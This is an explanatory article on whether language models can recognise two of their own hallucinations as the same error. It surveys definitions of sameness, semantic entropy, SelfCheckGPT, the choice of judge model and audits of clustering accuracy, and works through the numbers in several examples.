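# Can language models tell whether two of their own hallucinations are the same error?

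## What would make two hallucinations the same error?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. When asked a question, it writes an answer that is nearly always fluent and sometimes false. Researchers call the fluent falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), quote a dictionary definition: "a plausible but false or misleading response". Researchers define the term differently, however. Kim, Gal and colleagues, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. The word covers any factual error in 40% of them, only confident or plausible errors in 35%, text that departs from a source document in 21%, and text that contradicts itself in 4%. Defining a hallucination as a fluent statement by a model that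 is false or has no support covers most of this literature.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers' explanation is that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that developers tune to do well on them will guess.

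Three different wrong dates are a varying error, meaning that the false answers change from one try to the next. If the model had written 15 June every time, that would have been a repeated error, the same false answer in all or most tries. Judged by the answers alone, a repeated error looks just like a fact the model has learned properly, which is the practical reason to ask whether a model can tell when two of its false answers are the same. But "the same" can mean several things, and the answer depends on which meaning a study uses.

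### Why one question gets several answers

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call an answer produced this way a sample. Suppose a model gives "baseball" a probability of 60%, "football" 30% and "tennis" 10%. About six of ten samples will be "baseball", and two samples will agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

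A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. At temperature 1 the software uses them unchanged. At 0.5 it squares them and rescales, which turns 60, 30 and 10% into roughly 78, 20 and 2%. Two samples now agree about 65% of the time, even though the model has not changed. So whether an error counts as repeated depends partly on the temperature, which the experimenter cannot always choose. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any request that changes the temperature from its default.

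At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should in principle be identical, but in practice runs often differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They differed because the number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order affects the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which token is chosen. All 1,000 texts agreed for 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true, and it is already unclear whether they are one answer or two.

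A model's answer can also depend on how the prompt is formatted, even when it shouldn't. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent prompt formats. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, GPT-NeoX-20B averaged 29% correct, with a spread of less than half a percentage point between formats. Yet its answer changed with the format on 52% of the questions.

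### Four standards of sameness

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions three times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. One question was "What sport does Masahito Noto play?" Noto plays football, but LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right, answered "baseball" all three times.

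Two hallucinations could count as the same error if they use the **same words**. The three answers meet this standard because they match letter for letter, which a program can check without any grasp of meaning. A fourth sample that read "Noto is a professional baseball player" would fail the check despite making the same mistake. In a group of 181 questions where LLaDA tended to repeat itself, Darshan and colleagues found the same wrong answer word for word on 34% and in changed wording on 63%, so a letter-by-letter check would have missed most of the repetition. The standard can also treat different errors as the same. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its first birthday guess as "03-07", which means 3 July in the prompt's day-first format but 7 March to a reader who puts the month first. Both dates are wrong, so the same string can express two different errors.

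**Same claim.** Most of the research aims at this standard. Two answers are semantically equivalent if they mean the same thing, and the usual test is whether each implies the other. "Baseball" and "a professional baseball player" pass as answers about Noto's sport if we ignore the word "professional". Other cases are less clear. When Darshan and colleagues asked the model Dream where the Oscar statuettes are made, it answered "Hollywood" once and "Los Angeles" twice. The right answer is Chicago. Hollywood implies Los Angeles but not the reverse, so these are two claims under the strict test, though many readers would see a single mistake made at two levels of detail.

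**Same question, different errors.** Asked who composed "The Mission", LLaDA answered "various", then James Horner, then The Doors. The correct answer is Ennio Morricone. The first answer isn't a name, the second is a film composer, and the third is a rock band, so they have only the question in common. Marking each answer right or wrong doesn't distinguish this case from Noto's three baseballs, because both get three zeros.

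Two hallucinations could also count as the same error if they have the **same cause**. Suppose a model has learned nothing about Noto and falls back on whatever is typical for a Japanese name. It might answer "baseball" to one question and "Tokyo" to a question about birthplace. The words, claims and questions all differ, but the two answers can reasonably be called one error because they have the same source. The three wrong birthdays probably share a cause too, a single gap in the training data that the model filled with three guesses.

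The same wrong answer can also have different causes. Ganesh and colleagues describe a question about treating a pregnant woman, on which two versions of the model Llama3-8B made the same wrong choice. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the base version's answer kept changing, while the version with further training to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. The base version seems to have been guessing, and the other seems to have had a settled wrong association.

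Cause is the hardest standard to apply because the text of an error doesn't show what produced it. Kim and colleagues separate knowledge that a model lacks from knowledge that it has but misapplies. They illustrate the second with people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes of repeated errors, but don't settle the question. Repetition itself gives some evidence about cause. If a model spread its wrong guesses evenly over the 364 wrong days of the year, two of them would match about once in 364 tries, so a wrong birthday that keeps returning is not an even guess. Something makes the model favour that date, but the reason may be as simple as 1 January appearing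 often in the training text.

Even researchers who agree on "same claim" use different thresholds. Tan and colleagues take the model's temperature-0 answer and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5, and call an error self-consistent (their term for a repeated error) only if all 16 are equivalent. A single differing sample, right or wrong, makes the error inconsistent. Darshan and colleagues require only that more than half of three samples agree, which they judge by overlapping words, so the Oscar answers count as a repeated error. When they replaced word overlap with a requirement that each answer imply the other, between 15% and 47% of the wrongly answered questions changed category, depending on the model and the question set. A reported rate of repeated errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

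### Comparing, noticing and knowing

Whether a model "can tell" that two errors match runs together abilities that come apart in practice.

A model can compare two answers just by reading them. Someone shows it "baseball" and "a professional baseball player" and asks whether they amount to the same answer. Researchers call the model in this role the judge, and it may or may not be the model that wrote the answers. The judge needs no information about Noto, and it can be right about whether the answers match without detecting that both are false.

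A model that can recognize a contradiction when asked may not notice one unprompted. Suppose it writes a long biography that calls Noto a baseball player in the first paragraph and a football midfielder in the fourth. If someone showed the model just those two sentences and asked it to compare them, it might immediately label them a contradiction. But it won't necessarily correct itself while writing the fourth paragraph, because the task doesn't require a comparison.

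Knowing that a claim is false requires facts about the world, or at least a reliable sense of which facts are missing. Here too, what a model writes is a poor guide to what it can recognise. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collected cases in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Both models are now old, but the finding shows that a model can assert a claim in one context and reject it in another.

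If a question has a single right answer and two samples are incompatible, at least one of them is false. Matching samples may both be right or both be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show whether they are true.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

A judge can wrongly treat two different answers as the same (a false merge) or two equivalent answers as different (a false split). Suppose five samples about Noto read "baseball", "he plays baseball", "a professional baseball player", "tennis" and "table tennis". Of the ten pairs they form, the three among the baseball answers match and the other seven do not. If a judge merges tennis with table tennis and splits the professional player from the other two baseball answers, it makes one false merge out of a possible seven and two false splits out of a possible three, so it is right on seven of the ten pairs. A judge that called every pair different,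 without reading any of them, would also be right on seven. Accuracy alone is therefore not very informative, particularly when most pairs differ.

These mistakes spread because later steps work on clusters of answers that the judge has deemed to mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a false split. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put the year and the full date into separate clusters, treated the model as uncertain, and flagged a sound answer as a likely hallucination. Strictly speaking, the split was defensible, since the year does not imply the day, but it was unhelpful for that question.

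Studies that go on to detect false answers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A figure below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give wrong answers lower suspicion scores than right ones, which is a risk for any detector that treats agreement between samples as a sign of truth.

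### The trouble with "confabulation"

Many papers on this subject use the word "confabulation", but with different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a misconception.

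Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that persists through every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try, with no expression of doubt. If even one variation produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They would therefore class the sotorasib error, which Farquhar and colleagues call a confabulation, as a semantic illusion. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, and their uses of "confabulation" are not exact opposites, because Kim and colleagues check whether the right answer ever appears, not whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

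| Answers over many tries and rewordings | Kind of error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same false answer | Repeated | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Different false answers, never the right one | Varying | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| A false answer at first, the right one on some other tries | Varying | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

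Other sources use the word differently or avoid it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, applies it to any false content that a system presents confidently and to output that contradicts the system's earlier statements, a definition that covers every row of the table. Ganesh and colleagues write "randomness" instead, partly so as not to liken models to people. Researchers also disagree about whether an admission of ignorance counts as a hallucination. Llama 3.1 8B replied three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral, and Darshan and colleagues list this as a repeated hallucination because no reply contained the expected answer. Kim and colleagues class such a reply as an expression of uncertainty, not a hallucination.

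The clash can make compatible findings look contradictory. Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers vary in meaning, as a good detector of confabulations, while Kim and colleagues say existing detectors miss confabulations. Both can be right, because semantic entropy can't detect a false answer that stays the same across samples.

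## How does a model test whether two answers mean the same thing?

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turned the test of mutual implication into a step-by-step procedure, which Farquhar and colleagues refined a year later. A judge decides which answers mean the same thing, and every later step depends on those decisions. The result is a single number, the semantic entropy of the answers.

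### Sorting ten answers into clusters

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to each question at temperature 1, leaving out very unlikely tokens, and use these answers only to measure the spread. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and they mark this answer right or wrong.

The judge compares two answers at a time. Its prompt contains the question and both answers, and instructs it to decide whether the first semantically entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The judge outputs "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The software then swaps the answers and runs the judge again. The answers count as equivalent only if the output is "entailment" both times, which is why researchers call the test bidirectional entailment.

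The prompt has to include the question because the meaning of a short answer depends on it. "Paris" entails nothing on its own because it is not a statement. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris", so the two answers can match.

The first answer starts a cluster. The software compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster, puts it in the first cluster that matches, and starts a new cluster if none does. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in both directions would take 90 calls to the judge. If six answers with one meaning come first, then three with a second meaning, then one with a third, this method compares only 12 pairs, which takes 24 calls.

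### From clusters to a number

Semantic entropy applies the standard entropy formula to clusters:

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

The sum runs over the clusters, and P(C) is the estimated probability that an answer falls in cluster C. There are two ways to estimate it. If the model reveals its token probabilities, each answer s has a probability p(s), and

P(C) = (sum of p(s) over the answers in C) ÷ (sum of p(s) over all the sampled answers)

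The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. At 90% per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a two-token answer has 81%. Farquhar and colleagues first correct for length by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% in both cases. They concede that this correction has little theoretical justification.

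The other way needs only the text of the answers:

P(C) = (number of answers in C) ÷ (number of answers sampled)

The researchers call this version discrete semantic entropy. They used it for GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time. On models where they could compare the two versions, they found that it performed about as well as the first.

Suppose a model answers the question about Masahito Noto's sport ten times, and six answers say tennis, three say table tennis and one says golf. Using counts, the entropy is

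−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten equivalent answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. All ten of these answers are false, since Noto plays football, but the entropy would still be 0.90 if the six had said football.

Weighting the answers by their token probabilities can change the entropy. If each tennis answer had a length-adjusted probability of 0.8, each table tennis answer 0.5 and the golf answer 0.2, the cluster totals would be 4.8, 1.5 and 0.2. The entropy would fall to 0.67 because the answers in the largest cluster also had the highest probabilities.

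If the judge mistakenly treats "tennis" and "a professional tennis player" as different answers, it may split the six tennis answers into two clusters of three, which raises the entropy to 1.31. If it treats tennis and table tennis as the same sport, the clusters have 9 and 1 members, and the entropy falls to 0.33. A false split always raises the entropy, and a false merge always lowers it. After the false merge, an alarm set at 0.6 would miss this question, although the model had named three different wrong sports. *Position* (2026) argues that uncertainty measures of this kind are just clustering, and that the score can be no better than the clusters.

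Merging is often correct. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 0.94, and merging the two Paris answers gives 0.33. The false merge of tennis and table tennis also gives 0.33, so the entropy can't be used to tell which merge was correct.

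The sorting rule also affects how much one wrong verdict changes the entropy. Comparing an answer with only the first member of a cluster assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. That is true of real sameness of meaning, but it may not be true of a judge's verdicts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a different rule, which puts two answers in the same cluster whenever a chain of matches connects them. The Noto example has 18 pairs of one tennis answer and one table tennis answer. Under the chain rule, a false match in any one of these pairs joins the two clusters and lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33. Under the first-member rule, one false match might move only one table tennis answer into the tennis cluster, which gives cluster sizes of 7, 2 and 1 and an entropy of 0.80.

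The chain rule, however, handles missed matches better. If the judge fails to match the second tennis answer with the first, the first-member rule puts the second answer in its own cluster, and the entropy rises to 1.17. The chain rule still connects the two through the other four tennis answers, so the clusters and the entropy stay the same.

### How well the score picked out false answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of five question sets and six models. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), in which the model grades its own answer, and 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

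Some newer results are less favourable. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, although it was the most useful single signal in a detector that combined many. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, tested semantic entropy on the model Gemma-2-9B with 16 samples per question. It reached 0.811 on trivia questions that came with a relevant passage and 0.723 on trivia without one, but only 0.535 and 0.530 on two multiple-choice sets, where each answer is a single letter and there are no paraphrases to merge.

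The entropy of the model's first answer token, a simpler measure, did better than semantic entropy on all five of Manchingal and colleagues' question sets. This doesn't quite overturn the 2024 result, because Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a measure over whole answers, and Manchingal and colleagues were testing semantic entropy as a rival to their own method. They also found that semantic entropy was exactly zero on most prompts, so it cannot rank those prompts against one another.

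### Breaking up longer texts

Two biographies of the same person may agree on some claims and disagree on others, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are equivalent. Sampling one sentence again doesn't solve the problem, because the model may write about the person's family the first time and their profession the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn the text into short questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and then proceeded as follows:

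1. A language model splits each biography into factual claims. This produced 150 claims, of which the researchers marked 45 as false.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away the facts in it.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the biography up to that point.
4. A judge clusters the three new answers together with the original claim, and the software computes the entropy from the counts.
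5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

For this task, the researchers used a looser test of sameness, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. So "1998" and "1 October 1998" should match, and so should "Hollywood" and "Los Angeles". This avoids some unhelpful distinctions, but it also treats a vague error and a precise one as the same.

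When a model refuses by repeatedly answering "unknown", its replies all mean the same thing and would get an uncertainty score of zero, as if it were certain of a fact. The researchers therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contain a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

The resulting scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The method's main weakness was that its questions sometimes missed the claim they were meant to test. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a related difficulty with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A question about Ryan's profession may have several correct answers, so different answers no longer point to an error, but a question narrow enough to have one answer may be trivially easy.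 The method also requires a lot of computation, since six questions with three answers each make 18 new answers for every claim.

### Asking for support instead of sameness

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so it doesn't show whether the original claim is in the majority. Suppose a biography says that Noto plays tennis, and all three new answers say golf. Counting the original claim, the clusters have 3 and 1 members, and the entropy is 0.56. If two new answers say tennis and one says golf, the cluster sizes and entropy are the same, although the original claim has much more support.

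*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses a score that separates these cases. The method takes one passage, samples 20 more from the same prompt, and asks a judge whether each sample supports each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the average of the judge's answers, with "yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1. For the two Noto cases, the score would be 1 when golf appears in all three answers and 0.33 when it appears in only one.

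SelfCheckGPT tests whether each sample supports the sentence, but not whether the sentence supports the sample. A sample in which Noto won a national tennis title supports the sentence "Noto plays tennis", though the two aren't equivalent. More importantly, the judge never compares the samples with one another. If none of the 20 samples supports the sentence, the score is 1, whether the sport is golf in all of them or different in each. SelfCheckGPT can therefore suggest that a sentence is false, but it doesn't show whether the samples agree on an alternative.

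Manakul and colleagues tried this on 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, 73% of them at least partly false. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks false sentences above true ones. Random ranking scores 73 on these data, and asking about support scored 93. A version with an NLI model, which scores contradiction instead of support, scored 92.5.

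Biographical sentences suit this kind of check. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to GPT-4o's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The checks caught wrong solutions but had trouble recognizing correct ones. According to the paper, two solutions can share most of their steps and end in different numbers, or take different routes to the same number. Anyone clustering such answers has to decide whether to compare the reasoning, the result or both.

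### Who does the comparing

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to judge whether two answers mean the same thing: using a natural language inference (NLI) model, using a general language model, or comparing the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

An NLI model is small and needs little compute. Kuhn and colleagues used one called DeBERTa to compare answers by OPT, a language model with up to 30 billion parameters, and each comparison took less time than generating one token with OPT. They checked DeBERTa's judgments on short answers by hand and found more than nine in ten correct.

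A general language model can follow more detailed instructions than an entailment model such as DeBERTa. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters and helped detect errors well. For the biographies they chose DeBERTa because it gave a higher AUROC on their training data. Choosing a model by detection performance makes sense for building a detector, but the model that helps detect the most false claims may not be the best at telling whether two answers mean the same thing.

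Language models can also sort a whole set of answers at once. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) sample 20 answers and ask a model for a list of cluster numbers in a single call. They tell it to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital" and "Paris is the capital" count as one answer. In *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, GPT-5-mini groups answers that share a "core clinical idea", which can be the same drug or only the same class of drug. Two different wrong drugs from the same class could count as one error. The study acknowledges that several groupings may be valid.

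Embedding similarity replaces the question about entailment with a cut-off. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.75, which the researchers chose with the help of native speakers. The cut-off affects how many distinct meanings are found. When Manchingal and colleagues grouped one set of answers by embeddings, they found an average of 1.46 meanings per question with a cut-off of 0.5 and 3.22 with 0.8.

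Their own method comes closer to a model judging itself. They make five slightly different versions of one base model by giving each its own adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. These versions produce the candidate answers, and each version then judges whether two candidates give the same answer to the question. The candidates match only if all five versions answer yes. This rule produced 2.83 meanings per question. The figure fell to 1.32 when one yes was enough and candidates linked by a chain of matches also counted as the same, so the versions often disagreed about which answers matched.

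| Study | Wrote the answers | Judged them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT | DeBERTa | Entailment both ways |
| Manakul and colleagues | GPT-3 | ChatGPT, GPT-3 or DeBERTa | Support or contradiction |
| Farquhar and colleagues, short answers | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Entailment both ways |
| Farquhar and colleagues, biographies | GPT-4 | DeBERTa | Entailment one way, no contradiction |
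| Manchingal and colleagues | Gemma, Llama or Qwen with adapters | The same model with the same adapters | "Same answer?" |

In most of these studies, the model that compares the answers is not the one that wrote them, so the results are limited evidence of a model's ability to compare its own errors. The AUROC of 0.790 came from a system in which Llama 2, Falcon or Mistral wrote the answers, GPT-3.5 clustered them and GPT-4 marked them right or wrong. It shows that the spread of a model's answers helps predict its errors, but not that Llama 2 could have recognized two of its own false answers as the same.

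Even SelfCheckGPT got its best result when a different model, ChatGPT, judged GPT-3's text. With four samples per passage, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76 when ChatGPT was the judge and 0.73 when GPT-3 checked its own writing. GPT-3 could therefore check its own text, but its task was to judge whether statements were supported, not whether two errors were the same.

Manchingal and colleagues gave a model extra training on the question sets, then had it group its own answers. To check the groups, they looked for any that contained both an answer that matched the reference and one that did not. This check can detect when the model wrongly groups a right answer with a wrong one, but not when it groups two different wrong answers together.

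## How accurate are these comparisons, and where do they go wrong?

One way to test a judge is to compare how it groups answers by meaning with how a person groups them. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) did this with 131 questions that each have more than one right answer, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 100 times, and one person grouped the 13,100 answers. Several judges, including GPT-4o-mini itself, then grouped the same answers. The experiment therefore shows how well a model compares its own answers, although most of those answers were probably true.

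### Agreement with a person

McCabe and colleagues compared how the judge and the person grouped every pair of answers to a question. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge and the person either both put in the same group or both put in different groups. The table also gives normalized mutual information, which is 1 when the two groupings are identical and 0 when the judge's groups give no information about the person's. "Several meanings" and "one meaning" refer to how many groups the person found.

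| Judge | Agreement, several meanings | Mutual information, several meanings | Agreement, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, strict cut-off | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, loose cut-off | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

When the answers had several meanings, DeBERTa, the NLI model, was slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini on pairs but behind it on mutual information, so neither is clearly the better judge. DeBERTa did better when all the answers meant the same thing. GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20% of the pairs of its own equivalent answers, while DeBERTa separated 11%.

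Some of the 0.84 is easy to get. Grouping by embeddings with a loose cut-off, which merges answers readily, reached 0.66 while recovering little of the person's sorting. Only one person sorted the answers, so it is unclear how closely two people would have agreed.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, so an agreement of 0.84 means that about 38 pairs are right and 7 are wrong. These errors often occur together, because misplacing one answer can affect all nine pairs that include it. If ten answers mean the same thing and the judge separates one from the rest, 9 of the 45 pairs are wrong and the agreement is 0.80. GPT-4o-mini's 0.80 on questions whose answers all mean the same thing is therefore less alarming than it looks. With 100 answers, a judge that wrongly moved 11 of them into a second group would get about the same figure.

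The effect of a judge's errors on semantic entropy depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Of the ten false answers about Masahito Noto's sport, six are tennis, three are table tennis and one is golf, which gives an entropy of 0.90. If the judge groups golf with tennis, it is right on 39 of the 45 pairs (0.87), and the entropy falls to 0.61. If it splits two of the tennis answers into their own cluster, it is right on 37 pairs (0.82), and the entropy rises to 1.28. An agreement of 0.84 lies between these two cases, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the entropy is too high or too low.

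Sampling also introduces error. McCabe and colleagues show that entropy computed from ten answers is usually too low, because ten answers often miss the rarer meanings. In the simple model they use as an illustration, the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest would appear less than once on average in ten answers. False splits raise the entropy, so the two errors can partly cancel. An entropy that is about right on average is therefore not evidence that the judge sorted the answers well.

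### Audits of clusters and merges

It takes less work to let a judge sort the answers and then look for mistakes in the result. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 items from Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries. Llama 3.1 8B answered each one ten times, and a large version of DeBERTa sorted the answers into clusters. Claude 4.5 then checked whether each cluster held only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings, and people reviewed its verdicts.

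In the audit, the clusters were 94% accurate. Most of the mistakes were false splits between refusals, where Llama had said in different words that it didn't know. These splits are a problem for measuring uncertainty, but they matter less for comparing hallucinations, since a refusal asserts nothing false. The 94% is hard to compare with McCabe and colleagues' figures because Lamb and colleagues don't specify what they counted. If they meant that 94 of the 100 questions had no clustering mistakes, the result is much better than 94% accuracy on pairs, since one misplaced answer would make a whole question count as wrong. On the other hand, people who review a model's verdicts may miss more mistakes than people who sort the answers from scratch.

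The 94% is evidence about DeBERTa, a large NLI model, which was the judge in this audit. A language model only checked its work. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), whose own method relies on a language model judge, cites the audit as evidence that language models are reliable at sorting short factual answers. The closest figures for a language model are McCabe and colleagues' 0.84 and 0.80.

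Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, examined only merges. Eight open models answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which comes from the same search queries as Natural Questions. A small version of DeBERTa then compared 297,463 pairs of short answers and merged 9,812 of them. One person reviewed a random 200 of the merged pairs and judged 175 acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. The clearly wrong merges were 8% of the sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%.

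The 8% is the share of audited merges that were wrong, not the chance that the model merges two different answers. At that rate, about 785 of the 9,812 merges would be wrong. If nearly all the pairs the model kept apart were different, it wrongly merged only about 0.3% of the different pairs. Most pairs differ, so even a small false merge rate makes a noticeable share of the merges wrong. Chejarla's audit did not cover the pairs the model kept apart, so it gives no rate for false splits.

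Recognizing paraphrases did not help Chejarla's detectors. Chejarla first counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and then used DeBERTa's entailment judgments instead. With this change, the AUROC of every method based on agreement fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the two question sets. Semantic entropy with five samples, for example, fell from 0.824 to 0.808. An obvious possible cause is that DeBERTa merged answers with different meanings, but Chejarla did not test how these bad merges affected each method and thinks a larger NLI model would avoid most of them.

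### Longer answers and reference answers

*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares looser replies than trivia answers, which are a few words long. In its benchmark, a language model without access to a picture sends questions about it to a vision model. The benchmark draws five replies to each question, picks one at random, and has a judge count how many of the five mean the same as the chosen one. A count of four or five suggests that the vision model gives that answer fairly consistently.

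Two experts independently scored 100 of these lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge's count matched theirs on 66% of the lists and was within one on 91%. Each count depends on four comparisons with the chosen reply. If the judge got each comparison right independently of the others, 66% exact counts would correspond to about 90% accuracy per comparison. This is a rough conversion, because a false merge and a false split in the same list cancel out in the count. The judges were the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both versions' counts had a correlation of about 0.80 with the experts', so size made little difference here.

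Judges also compare answers when they mark them, because they must decide whether a model's answer means the same as the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checks GPT-4o-mini in this role against three people, who each labelled the same 200 answers by Mistral 7B to NQ-Open questions. The sample was chosen to include many cases where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, which probably made it harder than usual. GPT-4o-mini flagged about 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong, but only 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong by their labels. Most of its mistakes were therefore right answers that it marked wrong.

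Mistakes in marking can change which detectors look good. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE was the marker and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini was. The AUROC of semantic entropy also fell, from 0.836 to 0.729. A study of semantic entropy therefore depends on comparisons twice, once to form the clusters and once to decide which answers were false.

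### Kinds of failure

The BSkyB answers, "1998" and "1 October 1998", differ in their level of detail. "When did the service launch?" could mean the year, in which case the answers agree, or the exact date, in which case "1998" is incomplete.

Chejarla's rule for dates lets a missing month or day match any value. This would avoid the BSkyB split, but it discards precision. Chejarla points out that 2000 and 1 January 2000 would count as agreeing even if only one of them matched a source document.

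The lenient rule also creates chains. "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. Suppose a model gives these three answers and the software clusters them by the first-member rule. If "2000" comes first, both full dates join it and the entropy is 0. If 1 January comes first, 2 February starts its own cluster, and the entropy is 0.64 whichever cluster "2000" joins. The order of the answers therefore affects how certain the model appears. Chejarla notes this dependence on order, though the study specified the date rule without evaluating it on any question set. Numbers can form chains too, if each counts as equal to its near neighbours.

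Matta and colleagues' judge works differently but may have a similar problem. It reads one answer at a time and either files it under an existing label or writes a new one. If the first label is "1998", the judge could file every date in that year under it, but if the first label is "1 October 1998", it might not file a plain "1998" there. The prompt calls for labels that are as short and specific as possible, and these aims conflict here because the shorter label is less specific.

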